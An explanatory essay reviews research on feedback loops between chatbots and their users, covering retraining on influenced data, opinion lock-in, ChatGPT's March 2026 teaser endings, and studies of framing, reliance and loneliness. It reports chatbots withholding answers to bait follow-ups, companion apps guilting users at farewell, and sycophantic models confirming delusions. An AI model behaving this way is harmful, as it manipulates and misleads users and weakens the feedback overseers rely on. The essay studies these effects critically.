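Perdomo and colleagues assume the developer can draw fresh data from the whole population after each deployment. Companies often release a model to a small group first, such as early testers, and to everyone later. In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues ask how well results from the small group carry over to the whole population when both react to the model.

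Rodemann and colleagues give the example of a navigation app company that tests a new route model on selected users in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the test group reacts to the model's predictions in ways that make them come true, so the model looks accurate, but the wider population reacts in ways that make them wrong. The researchers prove limits on how large the resulting error can be, which depend partly on the share of the test group that changed its behaviour. The company can observe that share.

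German labour-market records from 1975 to 2017 provide an example. A job centre gives training to people whom a model considers likely to stay unemployed for a long time, and the training helps them find work. The more people receive training, the weaker the guarantee that the model's accuracy on the sample will hold for the population. So there is a trade-off between changing a group of people and learning from them. The guarantee covers the worst case, and the analysis doesn't show that accuracy often fails to carry over to the population. Still, the trade-off applies fairly directly to a chatbot company that retrains on its keenest users, who may have adapted to the assistant in ways that newcomers won't.

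Repeated retraining also carries errors forward, because an error in one round changes how people behave, which affects the data for the next round (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Inference under Performativity*). In a simple loop like the topic example, each round's error is ε times the previous error plus a new one. If the new errors are independent and equally large, the variance of the total error approaches 1/(1 − ε²) times the variance of a single new error. The total variance is only 7% larger at ε = 0.25, but more than five times as large at ε = 0.9.

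Gao and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, an educational example, and a language-model router whose choices determined which responses it later learned from. Ordinary confidence regions, which account only for sampling error in the current round, could miss the stable point far more often than their stated error rate implied. A developer who relied on them might conclude too early that the loop had settled.

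### What retraining converges to

The convergence result of 2020 covers only weak reactions, and a popular chatbot's effect on its users may not be weak. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies the strong case. He divides the average outcome into a part s(x), the stable signal, which doesn't depend on the model, and a part that is proportional to the model's own prediction h(x). In the topic example, measured from one half, these parts are 0.1X and 0.25tX. If training also penalizes large predictions with a strength δ, each round gives

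new h(x) = (s(x) + ε × old h(x)) / (1 + δ)

Without a penalty, this is the sequence that ran from 0 to 0.1333. For a positive ε, the sequence converges whenever ε is less than 1 + δ, and its limit is s(x)/(1 + δ − ε), a multiple of the stable signal. A developer can therefore make even very strong feedback settle by raising the penalty δ. If only the ranking of items matters, the developer can instead rescale the predictions to a fixed size after each round, which works for any positive ε.

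Hardt gives the example of a platform where clicks depend 90% on the model's display ranking and 10% on an item's quality. Repeated retraining still settles on quality eventually, but it may be slow. In his result for rescaled predictions, the upper bound on the remaining error shrinks by 10% per round in this example, so up to 43% of the original error could remain after eight rounds, and a tenfold reduction can take 22 rounds.

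The stable signal can include undesirable preferences. If people enjoyed being agreed with before they ever used a chatbot, retraining will preserve their taste for flattery. The ranking result also assumes that feedback is equally strong for every topic. Suppose topic A has a stable signal of 0.10 and an ε of 0.25, while topic B has 0.08 and 0.50. Plain retraining converges to 0.133 for A and 0.160 for B, so B ranks higher even though users cared less about it without the model's influence. A penalty above 0.5 would restore the order, but a developer would have to know it was needed.

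Hardt also shows how to estimate the feedback from the model's own history. In the topic example, the first retraining moved t by 0.1 and the second by 0.025, and the ratio of the second change to the first, 0.25, is ε. This would be an easy way to measure how strongly a model moves its users without a randomized test, provided that nothing else changes between rounds, which is hard to ensure in a real product. Someone could also use the estimate to exploit that influence, since ε and the stable signal are enough to calculate the performative optimum.

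For language models, Hardt considers training sets that mix human text with text from earlier versions of the model. If a fixed fraction λ of each new set comes from the latest model and the rest is human text, the distance between the model and human text is multiplied by λ in every round. Keeping all the old data makes the distance shrink much more slowly. If 10% of the text the developer adds each time is human, the distance after n rounds falls roughly as n^−0.1, so reducing it tenfold takes about ten billion times as many rounds.

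These results assume that fresh human text is independent of the model. If people have absorbed a chatbot's views, their new messages carry some of those views back into training, so part of the seemingly stable signal came from the model. Hardt allows the signal to change over time and shows that retraining can follow it to a limit, but people might have ended up somewhere else without the assistant.

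### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study people who do absorb a model's views, and they are much more pessimistic. They propose that the feedback loop between people and language models will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that later evidence can hardly change.

In the mathematical version, one language model and N − 1 people estimate the same unknown quantity. At each step, every person takes a noisy measurement. The model pools everyone's current beliefs and reports the result, which each person combines with their own measurements. People treat the report as independent evidence even though it already contains their earlier beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice. The model then pools these overconfident beliefs and reports the result back to everyone.

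The outcome depends on how much the model and the people trust each other. Let λ₁ be the weight the model gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the model's, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, everyone eventually finds the truth. If it is greater than 1, the group becomes certain of a wrong value. Each person gains only one new measurement per step, while the confidence passed back and forth between the people and the model grows exponentially, so the first few noisy measurements end up outweighing all the later ones.

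This result is compatible with Hardt's, even though independent information keeps coming in in both models, because both have a threshold above which feedback amplifies early accidents. Hardt's developer stays below that threshold with a penalty, or avoids the problem by rescaling, while nobody in the lock-in model knows there is anything to correct.

With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough for lock-in, which Qiu and colleagues call a relatively weak condition. This assumes that the weight the model gives each person doesn't shrink as the group grows. If the model averages people's beliefs instead, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), and lock-in requires λ₂ to exceed 1, meaning that people trust the model more than themselves. The researchers concede that trust in each person tends to fall as a group grows. They also mention forces outside their mathematical model that work against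 lock-in, such as fact-checking.

They then simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions taken from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum on four topics, including whether population decline is good for young people. It also played an authority whom the group regarded as an expert, but whose opinions came from the group. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale, at around 0.1 or 0.9. On one topic, opinions started out split between two camps and were extremely concentrated after 200 rounds.

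The simulation shows that such a loop can narrow opinion, but it provides little evidence of how easily real people would be swayed. The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence that might contradict it. One language model also played every part, so its own biases could have made the group's opinions converge.

### Looking for the loop in real conversations

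Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models through a separate website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in these conversations, arranged them in a tree, and measured how far apart the concepts in users' messages were, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated). The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

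One test checked whether users' messages became less diverse over time. Diversity fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. If what people ask were narrowing in general, diversity should have fallen for both models.

The other test checked whether the trend changed suddenly when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most outside influences change gradually, so a sudden change on the day of the switch suggests that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches with enough data. The result for GPT-3.5's last switch depended on the measure used, because three of the alternative measures showed no significant decline and a fourth pointed upward.

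The researchers also followed heavy users individually, controlling for time, language and other factors. Estimated diversity was again lower on all six measures after version changes, but only two of the differences were significant. The difference on the main measure was not (p = 0.07), and that analysis included only 181 users.

Even a well-supported kink would not establish the whole loop, because users may change their questions simply because a new version writes differently or is better at certain tasks. Showing a loop would also require evidence that the new version had learned from users its predecessor had influenced, and WildChat contains no information about what OpenAI trained on. Less varied questions also do not show that users hold false beliefs. Under the hypothesis, beliefs narrow even if the model gains nothing from agreement, so the loop does not require steering to be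 rewarded.

Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and say they don't yet know why the drops occurred. They suggest that AI companies run randomized experiments on their own chatbots, following the same users for longer periods. Outside researchers could try a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users but not others.

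## Suggested follow-ups and teaser endings

An assistant can influence the next request most directly by proposing it. Many chatbot answers end with an offer, for example to turn the advice into a checklist. A user who replies "yes" has sent a new request, but the model wrote nearly all of its content.

Some products now draft the user's whole message. The 9 October entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describes a beta feature of the coding tool Codex that predicts what the user will want to write next. After Codex responds, a suggestion may appear in the message box. The user can accept it with Tab and edit it, but still has to send it. The predictions are on by default for subscribers with access to the feature, who can turn them off.

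An offer makes it easier to continue, because the user no longer has to think of a question and phrase it. A user who was about to leave can continue with a one-word reply. An offer also draws attention to one of many possible next steps, which may be a task the model does well. For example, an assistant is more likely to offer a summary or a table than to suggest that a tenant call their landlord, even when the call would be more useful.

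Suppose every user continues, and a share a of them take up the offer instead of asking something of their own. Average approval on the next request then changes by

a × (V_offer − V_own)

where V_offer is the expected approval on the offered task and V_own is the expected approval on what those users would otherwise have asked. In the earlier example, an easy request earned 0.95 and the even mix of easy and hard ones averaged 0.775. If the offer is always for an easy task, and 30% of users accept it in place of the usual mix, average approval on the next request rises to about 0.83.

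Per-request training gives the offer no credit for that rise. It may still encourage offers if they make answers seem more attentive to raters, and the change in the next request is then a by-product. Withholding part of the answer should be harder to learn this way, because a rater who sees both versions should prefer the complete one. An ending that hints at missing information also makes the gap easier to notice than in the half-finished spreadsheet repair, where the user had no sign that the next column had the same fault. But a rater in a hurry may take the hint as a promise of something extra and not notice that the answer is incomplete.

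### Clarifying, offering and withholding

Endings that invite another message can look alike but do different things. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the assistant could have included the missing material straight away.

A model can't answer a clarifying question itself, because only the user has the information. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the launch post for a ChatGPT model, contains a good example. A user wants help with trajectory calculations for a very long archery shot. The model gives the basic range formula with a worked example, then asks about the distance, the type of bow and whether the scenario is realistic, because it needs those details to do the calculation the user wants.

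An offer of related work follows a complete answer. In TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions*, a journalist asks what a heart valve replacement is and gets a full explanation. ChatGPT then offers to cover what the operation feels like, how risky it is, the survival rates, and which famous people have had it. The journalist calls this clickbait but also says the explanation contained everything they needed, so the offer is closer to a list of optional topics.

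A teaser withholds, or appears to withhold, something that belongs in the answer. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* quotes an answer about the wolf cut, a shaggy 1970s-style haircut, which ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake" stylists make that can ruin the cut. The model could have named the mistake in about as much space as the hint took.

You cannot tell which kind an ending is from its wording alone. In another sample from OpenAI's launch post, the user asks which baseball signing of the last offseason was the biggest and why it matters for the sport's longer-term outlook. GPT-5.3 Instant answers at length, then offers to explain why the offseason felt quieter than expected, which it calls an interesting signal about the league's next phase. This sounds like an offer of related work, but if the quiet offseason really is such a signal, the explanation is part of what the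 user asked for. The older GPT-5.2 Instant, shown for comparison, does much the same when it offers to say whether the deal it chose helps or harms competitive balance in the long term.

### ChatGPT in March 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026 and GPT-5.4 Thinking two days later. On 7 March, according to MediaCat, ChatGPT users on Reddit began comparing teasers they had received. One was for a life-changing hack that takes three minutes, and another was for a foolproof method that fashion photographers use. Within two days, people had posted several guides on instructing ChatGPT to stop.

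Some users complained that the promised information never came or did not exist. This is plausible because a language model writes its text a piece at a time and can announce "one mistake" before writing anything about it. If the user says yes, the model's next answer has to supply something that fits. A teaser can therefore prompt a follow-up message that may be hard to answer well.

MediaCat suggests two possible causes. GPT-5.4's ability to handle longer work might have led it to prolong conversations, or people might have responded to such hooks in testing, which led the system to use them more. The first explanation fits poorly with OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4, which advertised "less back and forth". The second would be an engagement reward or a selection effect of the kind already described, but MediaCat offers it only as a possibility, and OpenAI did not respond to its request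 for comment.

MediaCat also points to a commercial motive. Most people use ChatGPT lightly (80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025), and better retention would make it more attractive to advertisers. But this motive does little to explain how the model came to write teasers. OpenAI had also said in August 2025 that it cared more about whether users leave having done what they came for than about time spent. Teasers conflict with that aim, because a user who leaves without learning the stylists' mistake has not quite done what they came for.

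In a release note dated 16 March, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant with a better tone in follow-ups and less "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". The note names only that model, but TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* reports the change for GPT-5.4 as well. OpenAI described a change in tone and phrasing, but didn't say that ChatGPT would make fewer offers or include the missing information in the first answer.

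### Testing the models without a system prompt

Some people on Twitter suspected that the models had learned to write teasers during reinforcement learning. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against this, using tests of several models without a system prompt.

The first test used a single question, "How can I rake my yard?", which had often produced teasers in ChatGPT. No teasers appeared in 450 runs across GPT-5 models. The second test used a random selection of prompts from AlpacaEval, a standard set of instructions for comparing chat models. GPT-5 mini classified 864 answers from eight models by how they ended, and found no teasers.

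| Model | Answers | Teasers | Offers of extra work | Only answered or asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 0% | 6.3% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 0% | 6.7% | 87.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 0% | 16.4% | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 0% | 16.7% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 0% | 18.2% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | 126 | 0% | 19.0% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 0% | 57.0% | 33.3% |
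| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 0% | 70.6% | 27.4% |

The judge marked three answers as teasers, but the author read them and reclassified all three. This check removes false alarms but can't find teasers the judge missed. Some of the samples are small. With 33 answers from Claude Opus 4.6, a true teaser rate of 9% could still produce no teasers about one time in twenty. The last two columns don't always add up to 100% because some answers belong in neither, including nearly a third of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

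GPT-5.4 mini offered to do extra work in seven out of ten answers, though no system prompt told it to, so the habit must come from its training in some form. Gemini 3 Flash rarely made such offers, so the habit isn't inevitable for a chatbot. GPT-5.3-Chat made offers in only 19% of its answers, whereas the TechRadar journalist complained of them after almost every response in ChatGPT. The prompts were different and the journalist wasn't counting, but the gap suggests that something in the product also encouraged ordinary offers.

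### How far this points to the system prompt

The author infers that a change to ChatGPT's system prompt caused the teasers. The strongest evidence is that they never occurred without a system prompt. If the GPT-5 models produced teasers in even 1% of answers to the raking question, there would be only about a 1% chance of seeing none in 450 runs, so the models' weights alone were evidently not enough to produce them.

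Reinforcement learning may still have played a part. A developer can train a model with a system prompt in place, and the model may then learn a habit that appears only when similar text is present. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated feedback behaved differently depending only on a user's favourite colour. The author also concedes that some latent property from reinforcement learning may have made the teasers easy to trigger by accident.

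ChatGPT also gives the model more than a system prompt, possibly including saved memories, earlier conversations and the user's own instructions. A direct test would be to add only ChatGPT's system prompt to the same model and see whether the teasers come back. The post doesn't report such a test. It also doesn't date the runs it does report, which matters if OpenAI changed the models themselves on 16 March and the runs came afterwards.

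The author's other evidence is that teasers seemed to appear in several models at once and then disappear from all of them, which would be odd if each model had learned the habit separately. But the author inferred this from when people started tweeting about them and which models they named, and calls it pretty speculative. OpenAI had released two models within three days, so many users would have encountered new behaviour at about the same time anyway. In the baseball samples, both GPT-5.3 Instant and its predecessor used a mild version of the same ending on 3 March, before the Reddit discussion.

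We know more precisely when the episode ended. The author could still get a teaser about raking on 16 March but not on 17 March, which matches OpenAI's note. We can't infer much from the speed of the fix about whether OpenAI changed the model or its instructions, because model changes can be quick too. OpenAI took only about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o in April 2025, and Cursor can release newly trained weights every five hours. "An update to GPT-5.3 Instant" sounds like a change to the model, but the phrase could also cover new instructions for it.

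The most likely explanation is probably that new instructions or some other product change turned the model's existing habit of making offers into teasers. But companies can also select system prompts by how users respond, as Slingshot AI did when it chose prompts by next-day retention. If OpenAI had kept a prompt because more people continued their conversations, users' later requests would have shaped the model's behaviour without any reinforcement learning. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this, but the LessWrong test could not have detected it.

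### Complaints about later models

On 5 May OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT and said that it asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. Complaints about suggestions continued. In *Serious Report*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a high school teacher says that a large share of GPT-5.6's answers end with two or three possible next steps. The teacher already has a plan for preparing lessons, and the suggestions often lead away from it. When the teacher asked ChatGPT how to stop the suggestions, the answer also ended with one.

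The teacher had seen the same thing in GPT-5.5, and strongly worded custom instructions made no difference. In TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'*, the obvious setting and the instruction "Do not ask follow-up questions" both failed, but telling ChatGPT never to end a response with a question worked. That instruction would not cover the wolf-cut teaser, which was a statement, and might not cover a list of next steps.

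Some of the suggestions the teacher saw may not have been part of the model's answers. The post mentions "Explore further" options underneath summaries of ChatGPT's memory, and custom instructions may not affect these if a separate part of the interface generates them. Others in the discussion suggested personalization, an unnoticed switch of model or very long conversations as causes, but the teacher had already tried other models and settings and had seen the suggestions in both new and old conversations.

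The complaint is about too many offers, not withheld information, so it doesn't show that the teasers of March had returned. It does suggest that even after their tone improved, follow-ups could still take people off their task, though one complaint can't show how common this was.

### What measurements of retention tactics cover

Experiments with companion apps, where a chatbot plays a friend or partner, give a better idea of how strongly a hook can affect people. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. The chatbots responded to about two in five with one of six manipulative tactics. Some responses tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving, and others were effectively teasers, hinting at something the user would miss.

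The researchers then tested these tactics in controlled chats, part of a series of experiments with about 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The extra engagement came from curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. Someone who writes back to protest counts as engaged, so a system that rewards any further message would reward the farewell that annoyed them.

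The tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. As with clickbait, what holds people's attention now can drive them away later, so selecting for next-day retention might eliminate a farewell that selecting for conversation length would keep.

The factor of 14 is the largest effect the researchers found, and the baseline is low because most people write little after saying goodbye. It would be a mistake to apply it to someone who asks ChatGPT about a haircut and hasn't yet decided whether to leave. Unlike complaints on Reddit, the experiments establish cause and effect, because the researchers controlled which farewell each person received.

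*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measures something else under a similar name. It tests language models for manipulative design using 660 prompts in six categories, with other language models judging the answers. Across 14 models from five companies, an average of 48% of answers showed the behaviour being tested. In the user retention category, Meta's Llama 3 70B reached 97%.

DarkBench defines user retention as a chatbot trying to build a sense of friendship with the user, particularly in untruthful ways. A model's score in this category therefore doesn't show how often it ends answers with a teaser. The prompts were written to bring out attempts at friendship, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so 97% is not an estimate of how often people encounter this behaviour today. A developer who wanted to know whether its assistant invites needless requests would have to measure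 teasers, offers and appeals to friendship separately.

### Help for people who don't know what to ask

The case for follow-ups is that beginners often don't know what to ask next. *Feedback on Forced Follow-Up Prompts in ChatGPT*, another forum post, objects that a question at the end of every turn makes conversation feel artificial, but accepts that it may help less experienced users who don't know how to respond. It proposes making the behaviour optional.

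The journalist who got the heart valve menu was only curious, but someone facing the operation might be too frightened or too unfamiliar with medicine to think of asking about survival rates. For that person, the menu could be the most useful part of the answer. Suggestions can also show people what a product can do. When OpenAI introduced interactive lessons in maths and science, its release note listed questions to try, since few users would otherwise think to ask for a diagram they could adjust.

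For the teacher with a finished lesson plan, by contrast, the same list of next steps is an interruption. A single default can't suit both people. Beginners are the least likely to search the settings for help they have never seen, which is a reason to have suggestions on at first. Experienced users then need an off switch that works, which the teacher did not find. None of this justifies teasers, because a beginner may not know to say yes and would then miss the important part of the answer.

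None of these accounts reports what share of offers users accept, and that share alone would be hard to interpret. If 30% of users accept an offer to explain survival rates, they might all have asked about them anyway, or the offer might have diverted them from a question they had meant to ask, such as how to prepare for the operation. To find out, a developer could show the offer to a random half of users, then compare what the two groups ask next and whether they finish what they came to do.

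Codex's predicted messages would suit such an experiment well. The suggestion appears in the message box, separate from the answer, so the developer can hide it without changing the answer. When an offer is the last line of the answer, removing it changes the answer, and raters may score it differently for that reason. How much people edit a suggestion before sending it would also show how closely it matched what they wanted. A high acceptance rate could also mean that the first answer left out too much, so the experiment would need a third group whose answers already include the offered information.

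## Framing and reliance carried into later requests

Users can easily spot and decline an offer at the end of an answer. They are less likely to notice framing and reliance, two slower ways an assistant can affect later requests. When an assistant frames a problem, the user may base the next question on the options, terms and premises of the last answer. Reliance builds when users find approval or ease in the answers. They come back sooner, hand over more of the work and check less of it, so they judge later answers more leniently. Framing can happen within one conversation, while reliance usually takes weeks.

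### How an answer frames the next question

Suppose a shop owner asks an assistant how to handle too much work. The assistant compares hiring someone full-time with hiring someone part-time, and the owner then asks which would cost less over a year. That question presupposes that the shop will hire somebody. Shorter opening hours and overtime for the present staff are no longer being considered, although nobody rejected them. The assistant's next answer will probably omit them too, since it depends on a conversation that now contains only two options.

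So far, the framing has only influenced the owner's next question. The model would benefit if its cost comparison earned more approval than its answer to whatever the owner would otherwise have asked. This is plausible because comparing two wages is easier than judging whether a shop needs more staff. But training would have rewarded the framing only if that later approval had counted in favour of the first answer. The experiments described here cover the steps up to the next question much better than the steps after it.

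### What people ask after an answer that agrees with them

The most direct test is an older study, *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), which recorded what people typed while they researched a controversial topic, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care. In the first of two experiments, 115 Americans used a conventional search engine, a chat system built on GPT-4, or the same chat system with links to its sources. All three drew on the same balanced collection of documents. Participants made at least three queries and then wrote a short essay.

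Coders sorted the queries by whether they fitted the person's existing view, without knowing which system that person had used. The main measure is the share of queries that fitted the person's view minus the share that went against it. Someone who asks three questions that fit their view and one that goes against it scores 50%. The average was about 1% with the search engine, 15% with the chat system and 16% with the chat system that gave links.

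The answers may not have caused this difference. The measure includes each person's first query, typed before seeing any answer, and people write to a chatbot in fuller and more opinionated sentences than they type into a search engine. One participant's query was a complaint about greedy, overpriced colleges, which few people would enter as a search.

The second experiment separates the two explanations better. The researchers biased the chat system by changing its instructions and the documents it could draw on, so that it leaned toward the user's own view for 73 people and against it for 75. The one-sidedness score was 43% when the system agreed with the user and 12% when it disagreed. Both groups used the same kind of interface and could not know the system's leaning in advance, so their first queries should have been alike, apart from chance. The 31-point gap must then come from the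 later queries. People made about 3.8 queries each, so the system's answers would have produced a gap of roughly 42 points among the later queries alone.

A third group, who used a neutral system, scored 16%. They were the chat users from the first experiment and had been recruited earlier, so the comparison with them is slightly less reliable. If it holds, agreement made people's questions far more one-sided, while disagreement hardly made them more balanced. People whose system agreed with them also didn't rate it as significantly more biased than the neutral group rated theirs. One participant wrote to the system, "Yeah, give me that information please", and then asked for the arguments in favour of sanctuary cities.

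Opinions changed much less than questions did. In the first experiment, Sharma, Liao and Xiao found no difference between the three systems in how far attitudes shifted or how one-sided the essays were. In the second, on a six-point scale, attitudes moved 0.27 points further toward people's existing side with the agreeing system and did not move with the neutral one. That difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). An answer can apparently change what someone asks next without changing what they believe, so a developer who surveyed users' opinions might miss the effect of framing.

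The experiments provide little evidence on whether one-sided questions lead to better ratings. On average, chat users gave answers on their own side more thumbs-up than answers on the other side (0.29 against 0.21), but also more thumbs-down (0.08 against 0.04), so the positive share of their ratings was lower for answers on their own side (78% against 84%). With so few ratings, neither comparison is reliable. GPT-4 also did not learn from any of these conversations, so the study is evidence of influence on later requests, but not of training that rewards that influence.

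### When the assistant supplies the words or leaves someone out

A writing assistant can frame a subject more directly, because the user may adopt its sentences as their own. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and shifted the writers' own opinions in a later survey.

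This is better evidence than the search study that a model's wording can carry over into a person's views, though the models date from the GPT-3 era. The experiment ended with a survey, so we can only guess that someone who has just written that social media harms society would ask a different next question.

An answer can also frame a problem by leaving something out. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Half got a version instructed to treat their actions as justified, and half got a version instructed to treat them as unjustified. Afterwards, people who had talked to the agreeing version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise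 repair the relationship.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found that the agreeing model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. They suggest this may be one reason its users were less willing to make amends. If so, the omission would probably affect the next question too. Someone whose chat has dealt only with their own feelings is more likely to ask how to reply to an unfair friend than what the friend might have been upset about.

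Telling people that an AI wrote the answer doesn't seem to weaken this effect. In a further experiment in the *Science* version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), participants read identical replies but were told that either a person or an AI had written them. The label made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. However, the replies had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective.

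### False beliefs that grow during a long chat

Experiments of this kind last minutes, but real conversations can run to hundreds of messages. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. (The Sharma of the search study is a different person.) To protect privacy, the researchers used language models to classify the conversations and summarize groups of similar ones.

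One of their categories covers conversations that could leave the user with false beliefs. Severe cases, in which Claude confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Claude usually went wrong by agreeing with what the user already believed, and less often by inventing information.

The researchers looked more closely at 7,200 conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind, and in most of them the problem got worse as the chat went on. In one group, users began by suspecting that someone was watching them, and Claude treated everyday events, such as a technical glitch, as firm evidence. Users took each confirmation as proof and returned with a more elaborate theory, often over 30 to 50 exchanges. This is a clear case of framing, because each answer confirms a premise that the next request builds on.

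Other kinds of conversation did not escalate in the same way. When users asked Claude for moral verdicts, such as whether a partner was being manipulative, most conversations stayed at the same level. They seemed to want the same reassurance several times, without extending the story.

It is hard to tell how much of the escalation Claude caused. A person in the early stages of a delusion may develop it further whoever they talk to, and the study has no comparison with similar people who got sceptical answers. The choice of conversations also favours escalation, because if Claude had expressed doubt at the start and the user had dropped the subject, the conversation would not have been among the 7,200. Sharma, McCain and colleagues also used summaries of the conversations to estimate the share that escalated, and they warn that these summaries were not always faithful.

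The evidence that some users adopted the beliefs is somewhat firmer. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having accepted a distorted view of reality, and some had apparently acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. Most still believed it when the conversation ended.

### How less checking can raise approval

Reliance can raise a model's later approval in several ways. A user who returns sooner sends more requests, which increases any measure of retention or total use. A user who delegates more sends different requests, perhaps for a finished letter instead of comments on a draft. A user who checks the model's work less finds fewer of its mistakes.

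A small invented example shows how much the last of these could matter. Suppose an assistant gets a share w of its answers wrong. The user checks a share c of the answers, always finds the mistake if there is one, and approves of everything except the mistakes they find. Then

approval = 1 − wc

mistakes the user never notices = w(1 − c)

If 20% of answers are wrong and the user checks half of them, approval is 90% and unnoticed mistakes make up 10% of all answers. If the user comes to trust the assistant and checks only a fifth, approval rises to 96% and unnoticed mistakes rise to 16%. The two always rise by the same amount because all the extra approval comes from mistakes the user would previously have caught.

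Per-request training doesn't aim at this gain, but a comparison of model versions over several weeks would include it.

Less checking also weakens later training. In this example, the user checks a share c of answers, always approves correct ones, and approves wrong ones only when they go unchecked. The average difference in approval between a correct and a wrong answer is therefore c. When checking falls from a half to a fifth, this difference falls from 0.5 to 0.2. A developer who trains on live ratings would then have a weaker signal for correcting mistakes, even though no training step had rewarded the model for making people trusting.

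### Trust after one agreeable conversation

For this to happen, pleasing answers first have to make people more trusting and more likely to return. Cheng and colleagues measured both outcomes, in their conversations about real conflicts and in an earlier experiment with 804 people. In the earlier experiment, participants imagined being in a dispute that an online community had judged to be their fault, then read an AI's reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. The table shows how much the agreeable replies changed participants' ratings.

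| What participants rated | Imagined dispute | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morality | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

The higher quality rating is the kind of immediate gain that per-request training already rewards. The other three ratings are about what might happen later. A 13% increase in the stated likelihood of returning is substantial for a single conversation, but people don't always do what they say they will, and these participants didn't come back for a second session. The experiments therefore don't show whether the more trusting group would have checked the next answer less carefully or rated it more generously.

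The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of agreement. In the live conversations, the other version was told to treat the user's behaviour as morally unacceptable, so some of the difference may reflect people's dislike of being scolded by a machine. A third group with a version that weighed both sides would have shown how much. Participants described the two versions as objective or fair about equally often, which suggests that many people take agreement for an impartial second opinion.

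Cheng and colleagues argue that training on immediate satisfaction could make models more sycophantic, and probably already has. In the journal version, they report that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This finding fits their argument, but it doesn't show which part of the models' training was responsible, or that any developer's training rewarded return visits.

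### Four weeks of daily use

Reliance takes time to develop, and the best-known longer study of it comes from MIT and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

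People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, spent less time with other people, and had higher scores for emotional dependence and problematic use. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for each person's starting scores. The association was strongest for emotional dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10, while the coefficients for the other measures ranged from 0.03 to 0.05 in absolute value.

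The researchers assigned the type of chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it. Use averaged 5.3 minutes a day and ranged from 1 minute to almost 28 across individuals. Someone whose month was going badly for other reasons might have talked to ChatGPT more and also felt lonelier at the end. Adjusting for starting scores doesn't rule this out. Participants also mostly ended up close to where they began, since loneliness and dependence at the start strongly predicted their scores four weeks later.

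Another weakness is that the researchers took the starting score for dependence after a week of use. Any attachment people formed in the first few days would have counted as part of their starting point. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't measure the average effect of using ChatGPT for a month.

The random assignment shows that design affects how long people use a chatbot. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, those with the neutral voice 5.56, and those with the expressive voice 6.16. Speaking may take longer than typing, but that wouldn't explain the difference between the two voices. More use did not necessarily mean more dependence. Among people who spent the same amount of time, Fang and colleagues found lower dependence with either voice than with text. This comparison is hard to interpret because the type of chatbot also affected how much time people spent.

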